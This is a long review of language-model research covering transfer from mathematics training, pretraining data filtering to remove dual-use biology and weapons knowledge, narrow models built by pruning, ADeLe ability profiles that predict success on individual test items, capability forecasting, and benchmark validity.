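In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan, Li and colleagues examined more than 20 openly available models tuned for reasoning. Most of the models that had improved in mathematics showed little improvement in other fields. The researchers then tuned two versions of Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone, one by imitation of worked solutions and the other by reinforcement learning from its own solutions. The reinforcement version also improved in other fields, while the imitation version often lost general abilities.

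The likely reason is that imitation changes the model more than reinforcement does. Imitation pushes the model towards someone else's wording at every step, including steps that have nothing to do with the mathematics. Reinforcement makes some of the model's own solutions more likely and leaves much of its other behaviour unchanged. Huan and colleagues found that imitation caused larger changes in the model's internal representations and in its choice of words.

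Cheng, Hao and colleagues reached a more limited conclusion in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025). They used reinforcement learning on six fields: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, simulation (predicting the result of a process) and questions about tables. Performance in mathematics, code and science improved readily with training on other fields, but performance in the other three improved substantially only when the model trained on those fields. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining, where mathematics, code and science are common and the other three are rare.

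The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Huan and colleagues mainly compare two methods of training on mathematics, and reinforcement learning can be the better method even if its benefits don't reach every field. Cheng and colleagues compare fields, including some that a mathematics-trained model is unlikely to have practised in any form. The results also come from different models, and a model with more logic puzzles in its pretraining data might show transfer when another doesn't.

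If Cheng and colleagues are right about the cause, reinforcement learning mostly spreads improvements to abilities that pretraining has already begun to build. Their comparison can't establish the cause, because logic puzzles differ from mathematics in many ways besides how often they appear in training data. A better test would be to pretrain two otherwise identical models, one with many logic puzzles and one with few, give both the same reinforcement learning in mathematics, and see whether only the first gets better at logic puzzles.

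## Making a model narrower by leaving data out

Because of transfer, a model may gain an ability from data on related subjects even when the data on that ability is left out. Leaving data out is therefore also a way to test whether abilities are separable. Researchers train two models from scratch, one with documents on a subject and one without, and compare them on that subject and on everything else. If generality is made of separate parts, the second model should do badly on the missing subject and as well as the first on everything else. If it still does well on the missing subject, it must have learned it from other data. If it does worse on other subjects, they probably depended on the missing one.

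Most of these experiments have a practical aim. Developers want a model to help with biology homework but not with biological weapons, and a model that never learned a fact can't reveal it from memory.

### Leaving out whole documents

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, with and without documents on dual-use biology, meaning biology that could serve both medicine and weapons. Their "strong" filter deletes every document that contains at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms, which removed 8.4 per cent of the pretraining documents. The "weak" filter does the same for the first 500 billion tokens, but for the last 50 billion it keeps the flagged documents that a classifier labels harmless.

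| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-use biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Dual-use biology, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general benchmarks, including MMLU | 56.0% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Guessing scores about 25 per cent on the first three tests. In the second, the model isn't shown the list of options, and the researchers check which of the four answers it assigns the highest probability. The filtered models fall roughly to chance on this test, but on the multiple-choice version the strong filter removes only 42 per cent of the model's lead over chance. Some of the remaining lead may come from skill at exams rather than knowledge of biology. On the original set of questions, always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent. O'Brien and colleagues had removed the questions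 that three other models could all answer from the answer options alone, but subtler clues may remain.

The general scores barely change, as we would expect if a model's abilities were separate parts, but the scores are rather noisy. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from a seven-point rise in predicting the last word of a passage, which removing virology data is unlikely to have caused. Swings this large could hide a small loss elsewhere.

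In a similar experiment at Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025) removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. The model's accuracy on questions about these subjects fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Chance is 25 per cent, so the model lost a third of its lead over chance. Its scores on MMLU, prose and code didn't drop significantly. This is weaker evidence than the first experiment that abilities are separable, because the unfiltered model was less than nine points above chance and had little ability to lose.

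### Leaving out single tokens

A document filter must keep or delete a whole page, even if only one sentence is about the unwanted subject. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter individual tokens instead. They use medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and try to keep biology, which is closely related. If an article about growing vegetables mentions salmonella, the filter can filter out that phrase and keep the rest. In one version, the model still receives the medical tokens as input but isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces them.

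They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and measured the damage as a slowdown, which is the computing power used to train the filtered model divided by the computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest model, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 with placeholders. The 7,000 figure is probably an extrapolation. If training data grew in proportion to model size, the largest model used only about 900 times as much computing power as the smallest, so a slowdown of 7,000 compares it with an unfiltered model smaller than any they trained.

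Predicting medical text is also a somewhat unfair test, since the filter stops the model from learning to produce medical words. Rathi and Radford therefore gave the largest models medical exams too. The models trained with token filtering scored near chance on these exams. They did slightly worse than the unfiltered model in biology and no worse in other sciences or the humanities. When asked about bone cysts, one filtered model described them as a type of bacteria.

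Filtering had more effect on larger models because unfiltered models learn more about the omitted subject as they grow. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues found the same in models trained on protein sequences instead of text (*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, 2026). They left viral proteins out of the training data and tested how well the models predicted the effects of mutations. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, the filtered ones improved 99 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones on non-viral proteins but only 36 per cent as much on viral proteins.

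The 36 per cent is a rough measure of transfer, since the filtered models made that progress without training on viral proteins. But the filter's effect varied a lot within the subject. More than three-quarters of the largest model's decline in predicting viral sequences came from one family, the retroviruses, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. An average over a whole subject can therefore hide parts where the filter had little effect, either because other data supplied the ability or because the unfiltered model had little of it.

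### Why separation can fail

Neighbouring subjects share knowledge, so any boundary between them is partly a choice. In Anthropic's experiment, filtering too aggressively mainly made the model worse at ordinary chemistry and biology. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of removing biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. The weak filter deleted only biology articles, so the biology in medical articles remained. The strict filter also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, which a developer might want to keep.

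The overlap also appears inside trained models. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes moving knowledge of a subject into "experts", parts of a network that are active only for some inputs, and then deleting those experts. This also removed knowledge of adjacent subjects.

Classifiers let through some unwanted text and reject some useful text. In the last stage of O'Brien and colleagues' training, the classifier readmitted almost half of the documents that the list of terms had flagged, even though it rejected any document it scored above about 1 per cent. The strong filter deleted all the flagged documents. Missed documents can matter even when they are rare. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, learned basic French from small amounts of French in English documents. Their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about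 11 per cent of tokens, and adding even a few random errors made the filter much less effective. A lower threshold removes more unwanted text, but also more of the text a developer wants.

It is also hard to tell which classifier will filter best. On a test set of invented documents, Anthropic's most accurate classifier was a large model with written instructions. But when it was added as a second check on real training data, the resulting model scored slightly higher on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. Chen, Tucker and colleagues suggest that the real documents differed too much from the invented ones. *DETER* (2026), which also uses medicine as a stand-in, warns that its results may not carry over to other subjects or to models with much more than a billion weights.

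Even a perfect filter wouldn't stop a model from using facts that someone puts in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and their filtered models did well on these when the prompt included the abstract. The filter had removed facts but not the ability to find an answer in a technical passage, which the models could learn from text on many other subjects.

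The experiments show that a developer can remove much of a model's knowledge of a subject with little measured loss of performance elsewhere. They don't show the same for other components of generality, such as reasoning and planning, which a model doesn't learn from any single subject. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works less well on tendencies such as rudeness, because these don't depend on precise facts found in a few documents.

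Further training can restore what filtering removes, though the effects of filtering have lasted longer than those of methods applied after pretraining.

### Skills as discrete units

Filtering starts with a full dataset and removes part of it. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) ask whether one could instead train a model only in the skills one wants. They build on a view of learning in which a model's abilities consist of many discrete skills, each of which the model either has or lacks.

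The picture comes from experiments with parity puzzles. A network receives a string of zeros and ones and must predict whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even, without being given those positions. If they contain 1, 0, 1 and 1, the answer is odd. In a 2023 study, Michaud and co-authors trained networks on many such puzzles at once, some much more common than others. The networks learned the puzzles at different times, starting with the more common ones, while the average error fell smoothly.

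If every skill takes 1,000 examples to learn, a model learns a skill found in one document in ten after 10,000 documents, but a skill found in one in 10,000 only after 10 million. With enough skills of different frequencies, the sudden gains on individual skills together look like steady progress. Michaud and co-authors conjectured that language models learn in a similar way.

If skills were also independent, a developer could build a narrow model simply by training it on only the wanted skills. The 2025 experiments do not assume independence. Each of four basic puzzles has its own four hidden positions out of 64, and the answer to a fifth, combined puzzle is the parity of all sixteen.

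Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on all five puzzles and 40 on the combined puzzle alone. Twenty-seven of the networks trained on all five learned the combined puzzle within 2 billion examples, mostly within 200 million, but none of those trained on it alone did.

A network that has found 15 of the 16 positions predicts their parity no better than a coin toss, so training gives no signal that it is close. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. A network that has learned the basic puzzles can work out their four answers and then find the parity of those answers.

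The network learned this narrow skill only with broader training. But the additional puzzles were exactly the components of the combined one, so the result shows that a skill may need its prerequisites, not that it needs breadth in general. A developer who knew the prerequisites could train on them and leave out everything else. For a real skill, such as drafting contracts, nobody has a complete list of prerequisites, but training on a wide range of text is one way to include them without having to identify each one.

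Michaud and colleagues call their puzzle "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars don't need to train on a broad collection of text. It is an open question how often real skills have this structure. Parity is an extreme case, since partial understanding helps with most real tasks. A student who knows half the rules of French grammar speaks better French than one who knows none.

### Skills spread across a network

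Another way to get a narrow model is to train a broad one and remove the parts the narrow one doesn't need. This would be easy if each skill occupied its own neurons, the small computing units in a network. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two unrelated puzzles, each a combination of simpler ones, and on the simpler puzzles themselves. They then deleted the neurons that mattered least for one of the two combined puzzles. After a little retraining, the networks could often still solve the other combined puzzle to some extent. Networks that differed only in their random starting values varied in how entangled the two puzzles were.

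The result was similar when Michaud and colleagues cut down a language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to predict Python code. After some retraining, deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least important for Python. The model therefore doesn't seem to have a clearly separate set of "Python neurons", or at least they didn't find one with this method. Targeted deletion may also have had an initial advantage that retraining hid. Because they tested the smaller models only on Python, the experiment doesn't show which other abilities survived.

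Further training can disentangle skills if it includes a penalty that pushes the weights of whole neurons towards zero unless those neurons help with the chosen task. In the puzzle networks, this removed the ability to solve the unwanted puzzle so thoroughly that brief retraining didn't restore it.

Shilov and colleagues instead separate the skills from the start, by reserving a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. Text that a classifier labels as biology changes only the reserved part, which is switched off while the network learns from text that is clearly about other subjects. Text with an uncertain label can change any of the weights. After training, they set the reserved part to zero. In a related experiment with English and Spanish stories, Spanish text that the labels had missed still mostly changed the part reserved for Spanish, so the method tolerates labelling errors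 better than filtering does. On Wikipedia, it removed more biology knowledge than either filter while keeping the same amount of other knowledge, though training took about 6 per cent more computing power. Skills therefore don't have to be spread across a network, but ordinary training does nothing to keep them apart.

### Building narrow systems on purpose

These results suggest that the most efficient way to make a good narrow model may be to start with a general one. For a given size and amount of new data, cutting down Llama and retraining it on Python gave better predictions than training a small model from scratch. It also beat distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one's predictions. The comparison leaves out the training that went into the general model, which is reasonable if someone has already released one, but not for a developer who would have to build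 it first.

The best method also depends on why the developer wants a narrow system. Leftover abilities do little harm if the aim is to save money, but they matter a great deal if the aim is safety. A system that scores well on its intended task might still have them, and a small model isn't necessarily narrow, so a developer would have to test for each unwanted ability separately.

Michaud and colleagues relate this to what generality consists of. If a general model is a large collection of circuits for particular tasks, developers should be able to move the relevant ones into a smaller model without losing performance. If its abilities come from one unified algorithm, a narrow model that performs as well may need most of that algorithm. The filtering experiments can't settle this, because under either account a model can lack facts that weren't in its training data. A harder test would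 be to remove a skill such as planning and keep the rest, but recipes, travel guides and computer programs all contain plans, so it isn't clear which documents to leave out.

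## Predicting success on new tasks from an ability profile

Someone choosing a model for a job needs to know whether it will do that job. The usual evidence is an average score on a benchmark. For example, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 79.8 per cent on AIME, an American mathematics competition for schools. With no other information, the best estimate of its chance of solving any problem in the set is 79.8 per cent, whether the problem is easy or hard.

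An average score also depends on the mix of items in the test. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of research the company took part in, reports that the same model can score above 90 per cent on one test of "reasoning" and below 15 per cent on a much more demanding one.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, try to predict success on individual test items by describing tasks and models on the same scales. People find such predictions hard, and in an earlier exercise cited in the preprint, they forecast GPT-4's performance only slightly better than chance. The method, called ADeLe (for annotated demand levels), first appeared in March 2025. *Nature* published it on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study’s model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026).

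### Rating what a task demands

ADeLe has 18 scales, each running from 0 (no demand) to 5+ (very high).

| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Attention and language | Finding specific elements; understanding text; expressing ideas |
| Reasoning | Forming concepts and abstractions; logical; quantitative; spatial and physical |
| Metacognition | Identifying relevant information; monitoring one's own thinking; knowing what one knows |
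| Social | Modelling other people's beliefs and intentions |
| Knowledge | Applied, formal, natural and social sciences; everyday life |
| Other sources of difficulty | Atypicality; volume |

A rubric describes every level of each scale and gives three examples. In one familiar puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket, and Anne moves the marble while Sally is away. Predicting where Sally will look for it might rate 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

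The last two scales cover features that make an item harder or easier without changing the thinking it needs. Atypicality is how unlikely the item is to have appeared in books, in tests or online, which matters because a model may have memorised a common item. Volume reflects how long a competent person would need to complete the item. For example, a model that gets 95 per cent of simple additions right will get ten in a row right only about 60 per cent of the time, although no single addition is harder. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance that a blind guess fails, which is 75 per cent for a question with four options.

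As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(l−1) can solve an item at level l, so about one in 100 can solve a level-3 item and one in 10,000 a level-5 item. But these levels come from reading the rubrics, not from testing people on the items. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) starts from items with known human success rates, uses a language model to help estimate how the world's population would do, and converts the result into difficulty levels.

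Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rate 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which gave 289,944 ratings. To check these, five of the paper's co-authors rated a sample of 900. Their agreement with one another averaged 0.83 on an index where 0.7 counts as good, and the agreement between their consensus ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86. Outside raters who had only the rubrics to guide them might agree less.

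### From ratings to abilities

To measure a model's ability on a scale, Zhou and colleagues plot its success rate against demand. For natural science, they take the items at each level and drop any that demand more on another scale. They then fit an S-shaped curve and define the ability as the level at which the model succeeds half the time. That level is 4.3 for Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, so the model should succeed more often than not at level 4 and much more often at level 2.

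The model got about 62 per cent of these natural science items right. If a tester repeated the 699 level-5 items 500 times each, the model's average score would fall below 40 per cent, but its success rate at each level, and therefore its ability, would stay the same. Unlike a value on the Epoch Capabilities Index, an ability also doesn't depend on how other models score.

The 18 abilities together form the model's ability profile. Zhou and colleagues give a simplified example with four:

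| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System's ability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Item's demand | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The system has more than enough of the first, third and fourth abilities. But the item demands level 4 of the second ability and the system has only level 2, so we predict that it will fail for lack of that ability. Comparing averages would wrongly predict success, because the system's average ability (2.25) is well above the item's average demand (1.25). The example assumes that a surplus of the third ability can't make up for the shortfall in the second. One could test the explanation by rewriting the item to demand less of the second ability and seeing whether the system then succeeds.

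Zhou and colleagues call such explanations causal, but the curves alone can't establish causes. An item that demands level 4 of both logic and mathematics counts towards both curves, so a model that is weak only in mathematics will also look somewhat weak in logic. Rewriting items to change one demand at a time would give better evidence.

High ability scores are also less certain than low ones. The fit includes an invented data point, zero success at level 20, which carries half of the total weight. This point affects strong models most because their success rates have not fallen far by level 5, so ability scores above 5 are extrapolations.

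### The trained predictor

Zhou and colleagues got their main predictive results by training a separate program for each model on that model's successes and failures, not by comparing abilities with demands. The program takes an item's 18 demand ratings and its unguessability, and outputs the model's probability of success.

The program is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. One tree might split first on whether the demand for logical reasoning is above 3, then on whether the item is easy to guess, and then output the share of similar items that the model got right. The forest can learn combined effects that the simple comparison misses, such as when a model gets hard logic items right only if the text is short.

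They compared it with two predictors that use the wording of the question. One is another random forest. Its input is the average of the question's word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each word by the words it tends to appear near. The other is Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model that they trained to predict from each question's text whether the subject model would answer correctly.

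Two measures describe the results. The first, AUROC, is the probability that the predictor gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen item that the model got right than to a randomly chosen item that it got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. A predictor that gives every item the model's average score also scores 0.5, because it never ranks one item above another.

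The second, calibration error, measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the actual success rates. If a predictor gives 100 items an 80 per cent chance of success and the model gets 74 of them right, the gap is 0.06. The calibration error is the average gap across ten bands of probability, weighted by the number of items in each. A user who wants to send risky questions to a person needs a predictor that does well on both measures.

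The table gives averages over 15 models, with stronger models counting for more. Each cell shows AUROC, followed by calibration error in brackets.

| Items to predict | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.839 (0.011) | 0.805 (0.032) | 0.840 (0.043) |
| Items from held-out tasks | 0.810 (0.022) | 0.740 (0.047) | 0.788 (0.075) |
| Items from held-out benchmarks | 0.747 (0.037) | 0.480 (0.114) | 0.692 (0.121) |

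On familiar tasks, the demand ratings and the trained Llama rank items equally well, but the ratings give more accurate probabilities. Once GPT-4o has rated the items, training the forest takes about four seconds per model on a laptop chip, while training Llama takes 300 hours on a graphics processor.

The ratings have a clearer advantage on new benchmarks. When a predictor uses word embeddings instead, its AUROC for GPT-4o falls to 0.40 on held-out benchmarks, which is worse than guessing. It had presumably learned which words mark the hard benchmarks in its training data, and those associations gave wrong predictions on new ones.

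These figures are from the preprint. In a post written after the *Nature* paper, the ADeLe Team gives AUROC for each model on the first two tests, and all values are within about 0.006 of the preprint's. The post doesn't give held-out benchmark results or calibration errors, so those figures come only from the preprint.

Microsoft describes the result as about 88 per cent accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This figure seems to be the AUROC for new items from familiar tasks, which is 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for Llama-3.1-405B. If so, it isn't the percentage of predictions that were correct. For held-out tasks, the AUROCs are 0.85 and 0.84, respectively.

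### How much of the prediction is about single items

AUROC can be high even if a predictor gives every item in a benchmark the same chance of success. Suppose a model gets 90 per cent of one benchmark right and 30 per cent of another of the same size. A predictor based only on which benchmark an item belongs to has an AUROC of 0.81 on the two together. The battery mixes easy and hard benchmarks, so part of the 0.84 could come from recognising hard kinds of task. The result for held-out benchmarks is stronger evidence, because the forest can't have learned their averages, but it could still reflect differences between benchmarks. Reporting AUROC within each benchmark would show how well the forest separates the items a model gets right from those it gets wrong in the same benchmark.

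The term "held-out" can also make a benchmark sound newer to the forest than it is. The 20 benchmarks come from nine sources, and six of the benchmarks come from one collection of tests about time. When one of those six is held out, the forest may still have been trained on similar benchmarks from the same collection.

The forecasts worsened more for reasoning models than for others. Between familiar tasks and held-out benchmarks, AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.14 for the reasoning models and by 0.03 to 0.09 for the rest. For example, it fell from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, but only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of this to a shortage of very hard items. Since o1 got 84 per cent of the battery right, the forest had fewer failures to learn from. Models that reason at length may also fail in ways that the scales don't cover, such as an early slip in a long calculation.

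A few of the ratings provide most of the predictive power. A forest with six of the 19 inputs typically scored only 0.01 to 0.03 lower in AUROC than the full forest. The six were knowing what one knows, unguessability, knowledge of formal sciences, forming concepts, logical reasoning and identifying relevant information. On held-out benchmarks, the smaller forest did slightly better than the full one for o1, at 0.74. A forest with only atypicality, volume and unguessability also did fairly well, although none of these is an ability. Good prediction is therefore weak evidence that intelligence has 18 parts. The ADeLe Team nearly concedes this when it writes that the initial choice of scales matters little, as long as predictive models then show which ones are useful.

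### What the profiles showed

The 15 models ranged from Babbage-002, an old OpenAI model with 1.3 billion weights, to o1. Their profiles differed in relative strengths as well as overall level. Knowledge depended mainly on size and was lower in small models, including those distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning models were stronger in logic and mathematics, and also in picking out relevant information and modelling other minds. Even a distilled model with 7 billion weights showed some of these gains, but small distilled models remained weak at spatial reasoning.

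Extra size and training in reasoning mostly raised different parts of the profile, whereas both should have raised all of it if one ability governed everything. This fits the results on reinforcement learning, which improved some fields much more than others. However, the reasoning models could write up to 16,384 tokens per answer and the others only 2,000, so some of the difference may come from the higher limit. The finding about other minds rests on only around 300 items.

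Abilities also rose less between the two largest models in each family than between smaller ones. For Llama, the two largest models had 90 and 405 billion weights and came from different releases, so they differed in more than size. Accuracy can't go above 100 per cent, so plotting abilities instead helps to distinguish a real slowdown from a test that has become too easy.

### What common benchmarks measure

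Zhou and colleagues use the same ratings to check whether a benchmark measures what its designers claim. A benchmark lacks sensitivity if its items cover only a narrow range of the ability it is meant to measure, and it lacks specificity if success also depends on other abilities. For example, a set of questions from the Chinese civil service examination is meant to measure logical reasoning but also requires considerable knowledge and metacognition, so a model could fail it without being bad at logic.

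The ADeLe Team gives 14 benchmarks a validity score. SciBench, a set of university science problems, scores highest, at 40 per cent, and nine of the 14 score zero. The score appears to be the number of abilities a benchmark both claims to measure and does measure, divided by the number it claims to measure, does measure, or both. This standard is severe, because a test that measured the one ability its designers claimed, along with two others, would score only 33 per cent.

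The zeros also depend on the choice of scales. Three of the nine benchmarks test reasoning about time, for which ADeLe has no scale, so their scores are based on related abilities such as quantitative and logical reasoning. The scores are better evidence that benchmark names are unreliable than that these tests are worthless.

A model succeeds less often as a test's demands rise, which helps explain the dispute over whether AI models can reason. Researchers on both sides can be reporting their results correctly if one side cites a test with low demands and the other cites a test with high demands.

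### Limits and later work

The scales overlap. In the battery, the rating for forming concepts correlates above 0.8 with two other ratings and closely tracks logic and metacognition. When items are hard in several ways at once, a random forest can still predict failure but can't reliably identify which missing ability caused it.

GPT-4o rated the demands, helped to remove faulty items and grade the answers, and was one of the 15 models in the study. It was also the most predictable of them. This could indicate a bias towards items that GPT-4o handles predictably, but Llama-3.1-405B was almost as predictable, so any bias is probably small.

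The battery contains only text questions with answers that a program can check, and it excludes tasks with long answers or more than one valid answer. It provides little evidence about agents, because tasks like those in ShellBench differ from these questions in almost every respect.

Newer models also pose a problem. The strongest model in the preprint is o1, from December 2024, and the ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since. Microsoft mentions gains for GPT-5 in logic, mathematics and interpreting what users want, but gives no figures on predicting its performance. A model that got 97 per cent of the battery right would leave only about 480 failures for training the forest. Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric, from 5 to 10+, for items that now rate 5+. That would need many new items, and raters who can judge the difficulty of problems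 they may be unable to solve.

A separate team at Thomson Reuters and the University of Oxford has tested the ratings for another purpose. Bean, Seedat and colleagues (2025), in *Scales++*, estimate a model's score on a whole benchmark from a small sample of its items. They rate every item on 16 of the scales, group items with similar demands, and run the model on one item from each group. One estimate of the total weights each result by the size of its group. A second fits curves of success against demand to the sampled items and uses them to predict the rest. The final estimate gives the first method a weight of

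λ = b² / (b² + v)

where b is the estimated bias of the second method and v is the variance of the first. If the bias is 6 percentage points and the first method's standard deviation is 3 points, λ is 36/(36 + 9), or 0.8.

Estimates based on 0.25 per cent of the items in the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of six benchmarks, were off by 3.2 percentage points on average. Those based on 2 per cent of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of academic questions, were off by 2.9. The second result is only a modest improvement on random sampling. Two per cent of that test is 50 of its 2,500 questions, and for a model that gets a tenth of the questions right, 50 chosen at random would give an average error of about 3.4 points. The experiment is evidence that the ratings are useful, but it tested predictions of total scores rather than of single items, so it doesn't replicate ADeLe's main result.

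### Forecasting models that don't exist yet

ADeLe needs a finished model, because its predictor learns from that model's answers. Developers and governments would also like to predict a model's abilities before anyone trains it. Scaling laws predict a future model's pretraining loss well, but they predict its success on particular tasks much less reliably.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, explain part of the difference for multiple-choice tests. Scoring one question involves three steps:

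1. Find the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write.
2. Divide this by the total probability of the options on offer.
3. Mark the model right if the correct option has the largest share, and wrong otherwise.

More computing power usually raises the probability of the correct answer steadily, but the second and third steps also depend on the wrong options, whose probabilities may rise too. In this invented example, the larger model gives the correct answer three times as much probability as the smaller model does, but still gets the question wrong.

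| Model | Correct option | Wrong option B | Options C and D together | Correct option's share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 2% | 1% | 1% | 50% | Right |
| Larger | 6% | 9% | 1% | 37.5% | Wrong |

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on five families of models and 12 benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between score and training compute across the models in a family. On ARC-Challenge, the set of school science questions, about 90 per cent of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first step. Only 40 per cent did after the second, and the third reduced the correlations further. The Brier score, which gives partial credit for probability placed on the right option, didn't solve the problem, because it also depends on the wrong options, so forecasters would still have to predict how their probabilities change.

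The models in this study had at most 13 billion weights, and many current tests aren't multiple-choice. Long tasks are also hard to forecast, because a small error in the predicted success rate for each step becomes a large error for the whole task. If a model succeeds at each step of a 20-step task 99 per cent of the time, it will complete 82 per cent of attempts. A forecaster who expected 97 per cent per step would have predicted 54 per cent.

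Average scores are easier to forecast than scores on individual tasks because rises and falls on single questions partly cancel out. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gadre and co-authors, who found clearer trends when they combined dozens of benchmarks. Another option is to predict the loss on the correct answer instead of the accuracy, as *Olmix* does.

One could try to combine the two approaches by forecasting a future model's abilities from its size and then comparing them with a task's demands. The preprint plots abilities against size for five Llama models and four distilled ones, but the curves flatten towards the top, so extending them is risky. The random forest couldn't be used, because it would have no answers from the future model to train on. The forecaster would have to rely on the simpler comparison between abilities and demands, and any error in the forecast abilities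 would carry over into the prediction for each task.

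## What an ability profile leaves out of behaviour

Forecasting behaviour from an ability profile assumes that the tests measure the abilities they name, that the model runs in software similar to the software it was tested in, that people agree on what counts as success, and that the model does what it is able to do. Most of these assumptions are reasonable for text questions with checkable answers, where ADeLe's forecasts are fairly accurate, but any of them can fail in other settings.

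### Defining a concept without being able to use it

GPT-4o could explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. But when it had to write text in that scheme, it produced words that didn't rhyme, and it recognised that they didn't when it then judged the result. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, name such failures after Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

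Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, predictable ways. Someone who thinks that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions expose the mistake. They define a keystone as a smallest set of questions that nobody with a human misunderstanding of the concept can answer entirely correctly. A model that misunderstands the concept in a way no person does might still answer all of them correctly, in which case the exam is invalid for the model even if it works for people.

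To look for such cases, they asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models got 94.2 per cent of the definitions right. The table shows how often the models failed to use a concept they had defined correctly.

| Task | Errors overall | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether an example fits the concept | 28% | 24% | 33% |
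| Write an example | 40% | 23% | 62% |
| Edit an example so that it fits or stops fitting | 40% | 29% | 52% |

(The paper gives 0.55 for the first task because it doubles the errors there, so that guessing scores 1.)

The experiment has no human comparison group. Students also memorise definitions that they can't apply, so a correct definition is weak evidence of understanding even in people. Mancoridis and colleagues partly address this by also requiring some correct classifications, but models that passed this stricter test did only modestly better on later tasks. They also judge that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make these mistakes, but a measured human error rate would be more convincing.

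Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether the models were consistent. Each model wrote an example of a concept, or a deliberate non-example, and later judged its own work. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32 per cent of cases, but o3-mini, a reasoning model, did so in under 2 per cent. In another test, the models took exam questions they had answered correctly, wrote new questions on the same concepts, answered them, and graded the answers. o3-mini's grades were wrong about a third of the time. The researchers treat these errors as a lower bound on misunderstanding, since a model can also approve a wrong answer. That is right only if every error comes from a misunderstanding, and some may be slips.

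All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with a 2026 model, so the error rates are a poor guide to current systems. GPT-6 Astra worked out unfamiliar rules in ARC-AGI-3 and acted on them efficiently, which suggests that the gap between understanding a rule and using it has narrowed, at least in simple games. Repeating the experiment with the original questions might not settle the matter, because they have been online since 2025 and could be in newer models' training data.

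The best reply to Mancoridis and colleagues is that a good profile should test whether a model can use concepts as well as define them. A profile that included their three tasks would have caught these failures. But their argument about exams would still apply to these tests, because a model might fail in some other way that testers who had people in mind never considered.

### What benchmarks measure

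In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), twenty-nine experts reviewed the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences held up to 2024. About 78 per cent of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16 per cent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53 per cent presented evidence that the benchmark was valid.

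The choice of test items can also make a score misleading. Pupils take the AIME mathematics competition without calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues point out that a score on these problems wouldn't predict performance with larger numbers, which are harder for language models. DeepSeek-R1's 79.8 per cent on AIME therefore reflects its performance on competition problems with convenient numbers, and its score on problems from an engineering office would probably be different.

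Other tests require skills beyond the one they are meant to measure. About a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a particular format, such as a structured data file, so a model that reasons correctly but gets the format wrong may look bad at reasoning. Bean and colleagues recommend testing separately whether a model can produce the format.

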